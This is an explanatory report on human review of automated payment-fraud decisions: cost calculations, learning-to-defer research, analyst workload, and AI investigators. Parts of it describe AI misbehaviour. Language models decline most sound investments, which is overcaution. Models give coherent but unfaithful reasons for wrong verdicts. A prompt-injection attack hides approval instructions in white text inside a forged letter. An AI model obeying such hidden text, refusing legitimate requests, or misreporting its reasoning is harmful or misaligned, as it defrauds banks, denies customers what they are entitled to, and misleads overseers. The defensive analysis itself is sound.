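|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | €48 | €1,200 | €4,320 |
| Block | €1,485 | €1,125 | €150 |
| Review on screen | €212 | €745 | €2,188 |
| Review with a call | €75 | €183 | €475 |

At Ana's 25% chance of fraud, an on-screen review is cheaper than approving or blocking, even though the analyst misses half of the frauds. Those misses account for €600 of the review's €745 expected cost, which is why the call helps so much. At a 1% chance, the bank should approve without a review, because the analyst's wrong refusals would cost more than the rare fraud.

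The same formulas give the limits of the review band. For a payment of this size, a review on screen is the cheapest choice between about 7% and 35%, and a review with a call between about 2% and 73%. A bank with better reviewers should therefore send them a wider range of cases. If *C* shrinks in proportion to the payment, a €10 review isn't worthwhile for payments below about €110, whatever the score. The average fraudulent card payment in the EEA is €76, which is below that limit.

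The calculation treats *p* as known, but the score may be wrong, especially when it rests on few past examples. A wrong score costs the most when it moves a case past the review band. If the true rate for payments like Ana's is 5%, approving costs €240 and reviewing on screen costs €301, so an unnecessary review wastes only €61. But if the model had scored her payment at 45%, the bank would have blocked it, at a true cost of €1,425.

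Averages for *m* and *f* can also mislead. Suppose the analyst misses 20% of frauds with stolen card details and 80% of those in which the customer was deceived. Reviewing Ana's case on screen then costs €385 if any fraud would involve stolen card details, but €1,105, only slightly less than blocking, if it would involve a deceived customer.

*C* is the hardest number to set because most of the harm falls on Ana and her brother. A bank that counted only €100 of lost business would put the cost of blocking her at €75 and block her without a review. It would do the same to every payment of this size that scored above about 3%. Customers bear most of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, so a bank that counted only its own share of *L* would approve too many of them.

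### From the reject option to learning to defer

Computer scientists usually start from a simpler rule called the reject option, in which the model decides a case only if it is confident enough and otherwise hands it to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If handing over a case costs a fifth as much as a wrong decision, the model should hand over every case in which it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. It would decide payments scored below 20% or above 80% and hand over the rest, including Ana's.

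The reject option takes no account of who receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel criticised this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) and proposed learning to defer, which also estimates how likely the person is to be right. The system learns from past cases that include the inputs, the true outcome and the person's decision. It defers a new case when

P(analyst is right | inputs) > max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

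The right-hand side is the model's chance of being right if it picks the more likely answer. For Ana's payment that is 75%. An analyst who misses half of frauds and blocks 12% of genuine payments would be right 78.5% of the time, so the system sends the payment to the analyst. For a payment with a 2% fraud probability, the model would be right 98% of the time and the analyst 87%, so the model decides. This version counts all mistakes equally, but a bank would compare expected costs, as in the table.

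Such a system is hard to train directly because the number of mistakes changes in jumps, so a computer can't reduce it through small adjustments. Researchers minimise a smooth substitute instead. Mozannar and Sontag showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that the substitute used by Madras and colleagues could lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data, and proposed one that leads to the right rule. Verma and Nalisnick later found that their substitute gave poorly calibrated estimates of how often the expert is right, a serious fault if a bank wants to use those estimates in a cost formula.

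Mozannar and Sontag also train the model and the deferral rule together, without penalising the model for mistakes on cases it hands over, so the model can specialise in the cases it keeps. Alves and colleagues think this is unsuitable for real use, because the model becomes worst at the cases it would normally hand over, which it has to decide itself when no analyst is available. This would happen every night at a bank with no overnight analysts. Alves and colleagues therefore train the model and the deferral rule separately.

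A bank would also struggle to train such a system on its own records, because it rarely learns whether the payments its analysts refused were genuine. Researchers avoid this problem by using data in which the outcome of every case is known.

The bank must also decide what the analyst should do with the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that the system chooses both an expert and any extra information to buy for her. The system must choose before it knows what the information will show, just as a bank must pay for a call before it knows whether the clinic will answer. For a given expert, the information is worth buying when it is expected to reduce losses by more than its price. In Ana's case, the call adds €30 to the cost of the review and reduces expected losses by about €590.

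Montreuil and colleagues also prove that a natural shortcut, training the choice of expert and the choice of information as two multiplied parts, can lead a system to pick the wrong expert. Suppose one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, because the information is expensive, while another has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. But the shortcut can rate each expert by 2√(*uv*), where *u* and *v* are the two costs and a lower score is better. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the system picks the second because the first expert's score includes the expense of information it didn't need to buy. They tested their own method on fact-checking and on a task with sensitive personal data, so its value for fraud review is still theoretical.

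### Sharing cases among a team

Analysts may not have time for every case in the review band, so a common approach is to start with the highest scores. *DKFraudNet*, a framework for detecting fraudulent users, ranks users by score and measures how far down the list reviewers must go to find a given share of the frauds. This makes sense if the organisation can't act on anyone without a review. If it can block payments automatically, reviewing the highest scores is a poor use of an analyst's time. Reviewing Ana's payment on screen saves €380 compared with blocking it, but reviewing a payment of the same size scored at 35% saves only €8. The saving is largest at a score of about 24%, where approving and blocking cost the same.

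When time is short, a call can be a worse choice than a check on screen. If a check takes five minutes and a call takes 20, an analyst with 20 minutes and four payments like Ana's could call about one and block the other three, saving about €940, or check all four on screen, saving €1,520.

The bank must also choose which analyst gets which case. Suppose two analysts have time for one case each. For case A, the expected cost is €100 with the first analyst and €120 with the second. For case B, it is €110 with the first and €400 with the second. A system that gives each case in turn to the best available analyst would send A to the first and B to the second, for a total of €500. Swapping the cases reduces the total to €230. For a whole day's alerts, a computer can search for the cheapest assignment that gives no analyst more cases than they have time for.

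*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a public dataset for testing such methods. It adds the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts to the million artificial applications in the Bank Account Fraud dataset. In the researchers' tests, the system declined the top-scoring 5% of applications in each batch, sent the next-highest scores to analysts up to a limit, and accepted the rest. They compared random assignment among the analysts with a method that predicted each analyst's errors and looked for the assignment with the lowest weighted total of errors. Each wrongly refused applicant counted as about one-nineteenth of a missed fraud. On that scale, the model alone had a total of 918. The table shows the totals when analysts could review up to a fifth of the applications.

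| Simulated analysts | Random assignment | Assignment by predicted errors |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 755 | 789 |
| Standard | 742 | 788 |
| Strongly influenced by the model's score | 813 | 810 |
| Using fewer facts | 766 | 755 |
| Biased against older applicants | 736 | 714 |

Review by the mixed team reduced the cost by 18%, but assigning cases by the analysts' predicted errors gave a worse result than assigning them at random. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate how often each analyst would miss one. Assignment by predicted errors did better when all the analysts followed simpler patterns. Although every type of analyst was about equally accurate, review helped least when the analysts relied on the model's score, presumably because they tended to repeat the model's mistakes. With random assignment, letting the mixed team review up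 to half of the applications instead of a fifth did not reduce the cost, probably because the extra cases had low scores and included few frauds. With assignment by predicted errors, the cost fell from 789 to 765, which was still no better than with random assignment.

These results show little about whether real analysts help. The researchers created each decision by taking the true outcome and flipping it with a probability that depended on the application and, for some analysts, the model's score. The simulated analysts therefore had knowledge that the model lacked, whereas the merchant's real analysts seemed to have little of it. The error cost also leaves out the analysts' wages. The researchers derived the weight of a wrong refusal from a target false positive rate of 5%, not from the harm to people left without a bank account.

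In a 2024 experiment, Alves and colleagues, most of whom work for Feedzai, got better results by predicting errors. They simulated nine analysts, each with about 2,900 past decisions, and assigned a tenth of the alerts to each analyst and a tenth to a fraud model. A single model, which took the analyst's identity as an input, predicted errors for the whole team. Training it required only one analyst's decision per past case, which is what a bank would normally have. When the cost ratio was close to FiFAR's and the alert volume was the smaller of the two tested, the error cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 for the fraud model alone, 4.0 with random assignment and 3.4 with the new method.

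The researchers report that the method cut costs by an average of 8.4% across six scenarios. But it did no better than random assignment in the scenario with fewer alerts where wrong refusals cost the least. In every scenario where wrong refusals cost that little, the system ranked the analysts' likely mistakes worse than chance would. A bank would therefore have to test such a method with its own costs and staff before relying on it.

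Assigning cases by skill can also be unfair to the analysts. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, her error rate will rise and she may look worse than her colleagues. Alves and colleagues propose giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, to compare them fairly and see whether anyone's performance has changed.

### Tired analysts and long queues

A daily limit on cases rests on the assumption that an analyst's last review is as good as her first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its system counts the cases a person has handled in a session and models her accuracy as rising briefly while she warms up, then falling slowly, then faster, and finally levelling off. The system learns by trial and error in simulation when to send her a case, within a limit on her total share of cases. Because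 handling more cases eventually makes her less accurate, it learns to save her for those where she helps most.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on image classification with simulated people. On one dataset, when people tired quickly, its average accuracy over different divisions of the work was 71.7%, compared with 67.5% for the best older method. When people stayed accurate throughout, the gap was smaller (79.7% against 77.3%), and dividing the work had little advantage over leaving everything to the person or the model. The system also did better than the other methods when the simulated people followed a fatigue pattern from a 1997 study of breast X-rays, in which the share of cancers radiologists caught fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The simulation treats every case as equally tiring and ignores breaks.

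If a fraud analyst's miss rate rose by the same 12 percentage points, from 50% to 62%, an on-screen review of Ana's payment would cost €889 instead of €745. Review would still be cheaper than blocking, but the review band for payments of this size would narrow from 7–35% to about 10–30%. A fixed band is therefore too wide at the end of a shift or too narrow at the start.

Queues add a cost that falls on customers. Suppose an analyst can review 12 alerts an hour on average, and both the arrival of alerts and the length of reviews vary at random. In the standard queueing model, if λ alerts arrive per hour and the analyst can review μ, the average wait in hours is

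λ ÷ (μ(μ − λ)).

Customers wait an average of 15 minutes for a review to start when there are nine alerts an hour, and 55 minutes when there are 11. The two extra alerts delay everyone else's payments, but the €10 cost of a review covers only the analyst's time. If the wait alone did €500 of harm to a genuine customer in Ana's position, an on-screen review would cost almost as much as blocking her.

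A bank could narrow the review band when the queue is long. This would shorten the average wait, but whether Ana gets a review would then depend on how many other people the system flagged that night.

### When the model is confident and wrong

All these methods use the system's own estimates to choose cases for review, so a case the system gets wrong with high confidence may never reach a person. At the online merchant, the model decided about 85% of transactions automatically. Suppose a deceived customer sends €4,800 to an investment scam, and the model scores the payment at 1% because she has paid the same account before. If 30% of such payments are fraudulent, approving each one costs €1,440 on average, while the bank's calculation gives €48. A genuine payment scored at 95% is just as unlikely to reach an analyst.

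Learning to defer could in principle do better than the reject option here, since it could learn that analysts are often right where the model is confidently wrong. But it needs past analyst decisions on such cases, and FiFAR's arrangement would produce none because the system automatically accepts the cases with the lowest scores and declines those with the highest. Pearson (2024), in a thesis abstract from the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, also identifies learning to defer's poor performance on data unlike the model's training data as a critical weakness. An unfamiliar payment can therefore cause errors in both the fraud score and the rule that decides who should check the payment.

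One remedy is to review some automatic decisions at random, which works much better for refusals than for approvals. In the earlier example of a million payments, the system approved about 994,000, of which 200 were fraudulent. Even analysts who never made a mistake would have to check about 50,000 random approvals to find ten frauds, at a cost of €500,000, and customers will report many of those frauds anyway. Checking 100 random refusals would cost at most €4,000, even with a call for each one. If 30 of them turn out to be genuine payments, the true share among all refusals is probably between 21% and 40%.

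Random checks mostly help future customers, because if the bank checks 5% of its refusals, Ana's has only a one in 20 chance of being checked. A small sample can also miss a problem that affects few people. If emergency medical payments make up 1% of refusals, a sample of 100 will contain about one, so the bank would need to sample them separately.

A rule based on stakes can protect the customer in the current case, because it sends a payment to a person whatever its score. A bank might review every payment above €4,000 or every refusal of a payment to a hospital, and a benefits agency might review every decision to stop someone's only income. Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how much reviewers can find out. If they only reread the screen, reviewing a €4,800 payment scored at 1% makes sense only if the true risk is above about 7%, so the score would have to be badly wrong. If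 they also make a call, the true risk need only be above about 2%, so the rule is a sensible precaution against even small errors in the score.

Such rules also have gaps. A fraudster who learns of the €4,000 limit can split the money into two smaller payments. The amount is a poor measure of harm, since declining a €60 payment for medicine may do more harm than declining a €4,000 payment for a sofa. A benefits agency can judge the stakes better because it often knows whether a claimant has other income.

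Appeals give the bank information from the customer, who usually knows whether a refused payment was genuine. Suppose the system automatically refuses 1,000 payments, of which 100 are genuine. If 40% of the genuine customers appeal and 2% of the fraudsters do, the bank will receive 58 appeals, of which 40, or 69%, come from genuine customers. Only 10% of all the refused payments were genuine, so an appeal is strong evidence that a payment was genuine, and this evidence wasn't available to the model. But the 60 genuine customers who don't appeal will still have their payments refused.

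Appeals are weaker evidence when customers have been deceived, because a scam victim may appeal as sincerely as Ana. If 300 of the 900 frauds involve such customers and 40% of them appeal, the bank will receive 172 appeals, and only 23% will concern genuine payments. The reviewer therefore has to investigate the payee as well as listen to the customer. The bank also has to hear appeals quickly. If the refusal message gives Ana a number that someone answers at three in the morning, she can send her own case to a reviewer before the clinic turns her brother away. A form that the bank answers in ten days would be too late for his treatment.

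## Whether AI investigators can replace human reviewers

A human reviewer helps Ana mainly by finding facts that the fraud model doesn't have, such as whether a clinic in Bangkok is treating her brother. Software built on language models can now do some of this work by looking up records, reading hospital letters and questioning customers at any hour. Software that did this as well as a person would weaken most of the practical arguments for human review, but not the argument that people are entitled to a human decision.

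### How an AI investigator works

A fraud model turns a fixed list of inputs into a score. An AI investigator usually starts with a case that such a model has flagged and uses a language model to choose what to look up next. In Ana's case, it might retrieve her past payments, search for the clinic, and ask her for a letter. It adds each result to the text the language model uses to choose the next step. Once it has enough evidence or reaches a step limit, it writes a verdict with reasons.

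An AI investigator could help most with missing context, as long as it can look beyond the model's inputs, for example by contacting the clinic.

It could also help with rare cases, because language models learn from large amounts of text, not only from payments. Ana's bank may have records of just 12 similar payments, but many people have written about paying a relative's hospital bill abroad. A language model could therefore recognise the accident as a good reason for the payment, as Meehl's observer recognised the broken leg. But people have also written a lot about scams that begin with an invented accident, and general knowledge doesn't show whether this accident happened.

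Inherited bias would be the hardest to remove. An AI investigator that sees only flagged cases can't find fraud among claimants nobody flagged, and neither can a human reviewer. The AI may also read earlier investigators' notes and repeat their suspicions. Cheap AI investigations could help if an agency ran them on randomly chosen claims. With a 2% fraud rate, 10,000 random claims would include about 200 fraudulent ones. But if the AI wrongly reported fraud in 1% of the honest claims, it would add about 98 false findings to the agency's records.

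### Tests against conventional fraud models

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested whether an AI investigator improves on the model that flagged the case. The test used 60 synthetic payments from PaySim, a simulator of mobile-phone payments. Half were fraudulent, and a conventional fraud model had scored all of them between 20% and 80%. The investigator, a language model, could retrieve the payment details, the score and the inputs that had affected it most, the links between the accounts, and the most similar past cases. It had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

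The AI investigator was right in 39 cases. Treating every payment scored at 50% or more as fraud would have been right in 43. The two methods disagreed on eight payments, each of which the investigator judged "not fraud" despite a score of at least 50%. Six of the eight were fraudulent, including a large withdrawal through an account that had received money from nine different senders. The investigator wrote that the fraud score was "the strongest piece of evidence", but it cleared the withdrawal because the nearest honest case was more similar than the nearest fraudulent one.

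If the investigator's changes were as likely to help as to hurt, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the investigator was better, or establish that it was worse. Its sample also had a much higher share of fraud than a real review band. If 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as at the online merchant, the same pattern would release three more fraudulent payments and nearly six more honest ones in every 100. Accuracy would rise, but under the merchant's assumed costs, the extra fraud would lose about twice as much as releasing the extra honest payments would save.

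The investigator never escalated a case, so Sharma tried a rule that sends a case to a person when the verdict contradicts a fraud score of at most 35% or at least 65%. The rule selected two cases, and the investigator was wrong about both. But Sharma devised the rule after seeing the results, and the investigator was right in only 67% of the remaining 58 cases, below the fraud model's 72% on the full sample.

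PaySim contains no hospital letters, and the investigator had no clinic to call. It was mostly in the same position as the merchant's analysts, who read much the same data as the fraud model. No human analysts judged the 60 cases. The language model, Llama 3.3 70B, dates from 2024 and is much less capable than the best current models.

Retrieved evidence made a large difference in another synthetic test. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, studied alerts about possible money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime. Their main dataset has 20,000 artificial alerts that resemble a real bank's. They compared methods by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of suspicious alerts that a method catches:

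F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The last column of the table converts their results into the number of false alarms each method would raise in a set of alerts that included 100 suspicious ones.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 355 |
| Conventional model | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 91 |
| Model of links between accounts | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 83 |
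| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 134 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 76 |
| Language model with evidence and extra checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 67 |

The retrieved evidence included bank policies, customer records, related transactions and notes on similar cases. The extra checks removed or changed a fact that the verdict supposedly relied on, then tested whether the verdict and its reasons changed as they should. Of the items that the language model cited, 38% did not exist when it worked without retrieved evidence, compared with 4% when it had that evidence.

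So a language model needs good evidence to be useful here, and with that evidence it did slightly better than the best conventional model. The size of this advantage at a real bank is uncertain, because Torres and colleagues wrote the policy documents and generated the case notes themselves, and real files are unlikely to be as tidy. They also did not compare the system with human investigators.

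### Tests that involved people

An investigator that talks to customers also must not be swayed by a deceived customer who insists that everything is fine. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared seven language models with 1,201 American adults who were recruited online and not selected for professional experience. Each model and participant advised an investor on invented investments that were sound, risky or fraudulent. The investor then argued back, for example by claiming to have researched the scheme.

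In their first answers, people endorsed 13% to 14% of the fraudulent investments and the language models endorsed none. Under pressure, 16% to 26% of the people who had given a warning reported dropping it, compared with at most 8% for the models. The models differed, and GPT-4o mini's warnings became much weaker once the investor objected. The frauds were fairly obvious, such as a fund promising returns of 40% a year with no ups and downs.

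The models were also cautious about sound investments, endorsing only 44% of them, while people endorsed 78%. Suppose 1,000 customers each ask about one investment, and 50 of the investments are fraudulent. At these rates, people would endorse about seven frauds and fail to endorse 206 sound investments. The models would endorse no frauds but fail to endorse 531 sound investments. Failing to endorse an investment is milder than refusing a payment, and Powdthavee counted a model's advice to consult a professional first as no endorsement. Still, if a bank let such a model block payments, it might stop many honest customers like Ana.

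Only one of these experiments used real cases and professional analysts. It comes from OCBC, a bank in Singapore, where the AI assisted the analysts rather than competing with them. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's system for finding money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. A conventional model scores customers, and a language model summarises the ten inputs that most affected each score. Three analysts then make the decisions.

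In the first month of use, the analysts confirmed 89% of alerts, compared with 61% under the bank's old rules. Monthly alerts also rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269. Most of this improvement probably came from the new scoring model, since the summaries add no facts about the customer, but OCBC didn't try the model without the summaries. The analysts who read the summaries also decided which alerts were correct, so a persuasive summary could have raised the confirmation rate by leading them to confirm innocent customers as mules.

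Analysts said the summaries saved them effort. In a test on 20 cases, the language model that OCBC chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Errors among the three models tested included overstating an input's effect tenfold. Age influenced the fraud scores more than any other input, with older customers scoring higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that criminals may find older people easier to recruit. But if earlier investigators had just been more suspicious of older customers, the summaries would present that suspicion as evidence, and the analysts' confirmations would become labels for the next model.

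### What the tests leave out

AI investigators are attractive mainly because they are fast and cheap, but researchers rarely report their speed or cost. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 49 sources, including 18 on fraud and investigations. None of the 18 gave a clear figure for the time or money each decision took, and none tested calibration. Only three included evidence from reviewers, users or full investigations, and few tested whether someone could manipulate the system.

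A bank needs these figures to decide which cases the investigator should handle. In OCBC's test, summaries took 6 to 40 seconds each, depending on the language model. That is fast enough for alerts that analysts read later, but too slow to approve an ordinary card payment while the customer waits. If the investigator's confidence scores were poorly calibrated, mistakes with high confidence scores would not reach human reviewers, as also happens with fraud scores.

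Gabani coded the sources alone and stopped collecting them in May 2026. The review also covers little of the fraud work inside banks, which have reason to keep their results secret because criminals could use them. Some banks may have much better evidence than researchers have published.

### AI investigators in use

Banks have started to use these systems, and they give their staff very different roles. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) reports that an AI investigator at Starling, a British online bank, examines alerts about suspicious transactions, writes up the evidence and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling has not disclosed how many of these decisions a person reviews, or how often the alerts are false.

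FIS, an American supplier of banking software, takes a more cautious approach with an investigator that uses Anthropic's Claude models and became available to all American banks in October 2026. According to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026), the system only makes recommendations, and an analyst must confirm the outcome before any case can close. Amalgamated Bank, which helped to design it, expects first reviews to take over 90% less time. If that projection is right, a 20-minute review would take less than two minutes, which is enough to read the AI's account but probably not to check it. The analyst would then be as exposed to automation bias as one who sees only a score.

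The other figures come from companies selling such products. The Italian company Cleafy claims that its system investigates every fraud signal in under four minutes, versus more than four hours by hand, and that three European banks use it, according to The Paypers' *Cleafy launches Nyx fraud investigation platform*. Feedzai reports a smaller improvement, with analysts spending 20% less time on each alert. It also says that most trials of AI agents at financial institutions have not made work more efficient, according to The Paypers' *Feedzai launches Farol AI agent for fraud*. Feedzai blames agents that run separately from the bank's live data, a problem it claims its own product solves.

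Starling also has an AI agent that questions customers who have agreed to use it. If someone plans to send £3,000 for a new partner's flight, the agent asks how they met and why the partner can't pay. When the answers resemble a known scam, it suggests calling the bank's support team. The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches AI Scam Intelligence agent* reports that an earlier version, which checked online marketplace listings, led to a 300% increase in the rate at which customers cancelled suspicious payments. The figure doesn't show how many of those payments were for scams.

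### The case for replacing reviewers

Most customers a fraud model refuses never get a careful human review, so for them the choice may be between an AI investigation and none. In the earlier example of a million payments, analysts would need about 480 hours to review the 5,795 flags. At 17 seconds per flag, software would need about 27 hours of processing, which a bank could split among many copies running at once. Ana's case would not wait in a queue at three in the morning or reach an analyst at the end of a long shift.

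Cheaper investigations would also help people who make small payments. At €10 per review, checking a payment below about €110 costs more than it saves. If an AI investigator made the same mistakes as the analyst but cost 50 cents per review, that limit would fall to about €5.50, and a €60 payment for medicine would be worth investigating.

An AI investigator can make mistakes and still do better than people. The merchant's analysts missed half of the frauds, and most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have. Like a fraud model, an AI investigator is easier to test than a person, and a bank that finds a fault can correct every copy at once.

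The weaknesses AI investigators show in today's tests may not last. Sharma's investigator was an older language model with four tools and little new information to find. A better one could search all the bank's records, and might eventually call the clinic, speak Thai to the receptionist and learn the same facts a human caller would. Meehl would have told the bank to count how often analysts and AI investigators were each right. To do so, the bank could randomly assign flagged cases to analysts, to AI investigators or to both, and then track the outcomes, including those of refused payments. None of the five studies made that comparison.

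### The case for keeping a person

An AI investigator can repeat the fraud model's mistakes when both depend on the same records. An investigator that relied on HMRC's travel data, which left out ferry journeys home, could write a clear, well-sourced report that wrongly concluded a family had emigrated. An investigator that worked only from an automated system's alerts would also miss any case the system never passed on. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions* reports that Metro Bank failed to monitor over 60 million transactions because of faults in its automated system.

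Using a second AI investigator to check the first may add little protection if both make the same mistakes. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 100 honest customers, and the first investigator clears 80 of them. If the second is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it would clear 16 of the remaining 20 and leave four. But if 15 of the 20 mistakes come from a false record or a pattern of reasoning that both systems share, the second would clear only four and leave 16.

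People share blind spots too, as Michigan's investigators did when they applied the agency's averaging rule. But 50 analysts have different experiences, so one may notice what the others missed, while 50 copies of the same software lack that variety. If several banks build their AI investigators on the same language model, a customer refused by one bank may also be refused by the next.

Fraudsters can also hide instructions in a document that the language model will read, an attack called prompt injection. A forged hospital letter could contain a line in white type telling the system to approve the payment. Gabani cites a large public competition in which all 13 leading models were vulnerable and between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded. If attempts succeed independently, a fraudster who makes 20 has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate and an 83% chance at the higher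 one.

A forged letter can fool an analyst too, but the hidden line can fool only the AI, and a trick that works on one copy of the software works on every copy until the bank notices. Banks can limit the number of attempts and prevent the part of the system that reads documents from releasing money. They can also confirm the letter directly with the clinic, which protects against ordinary forgery as well. With these defences available, the risk of manipulation is a stronger reason to restrict what an AI investigator may do on its own than to have a person read every file.

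Accountability doesn't require a person on every case either. In 2024 Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, fined Starling £29 million for failures in its financial crime controls, including its automated screening. Until early 2023 the bank had checked customers against only part of the British sanctions list. The FCA held the bank responsible even though software did the checking. But somebody has to understand the software well enough to find such a fault, and an AI investigator's written reasons may not help. Sharma's investigator gave coherent reasons for its wrong verdicts. Gabani also cites research in which language models' explanations differed sharply from other measures of what had influenced their answers.

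Better technology could address many of these objections, but not the demand to be heard by another person. Many respondents to the British welfare survey wanted a human caseworker even if an AI were equally fast and accurate.

The strength of this demand depends on what the bank or agency does to the person. If the clinic needs the money tonight, Ana may well prefer a correct answer in 17 seconds to a conversation with an analyst in the morning. If the bank closes her account or reports her to the police, she has better reason to want someone who can reverse the decision and who must listen to her and defend the decision if she complains. An AI investigator could record her story accurately and ask good questions, but nobody can discipline it or call it as a witness in court.

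A bank that used people only for such hearings would have to keep them in practice. Allegheny County's call workers had that practice before they saw any scores, but analysts who had only read an AI's conclusions might not know what to ask Ana or when to doubt the file. The bank could train them by having them investigate some ordinary cases from scratch, without seeing the AI's verdict, and accept the extra cost.
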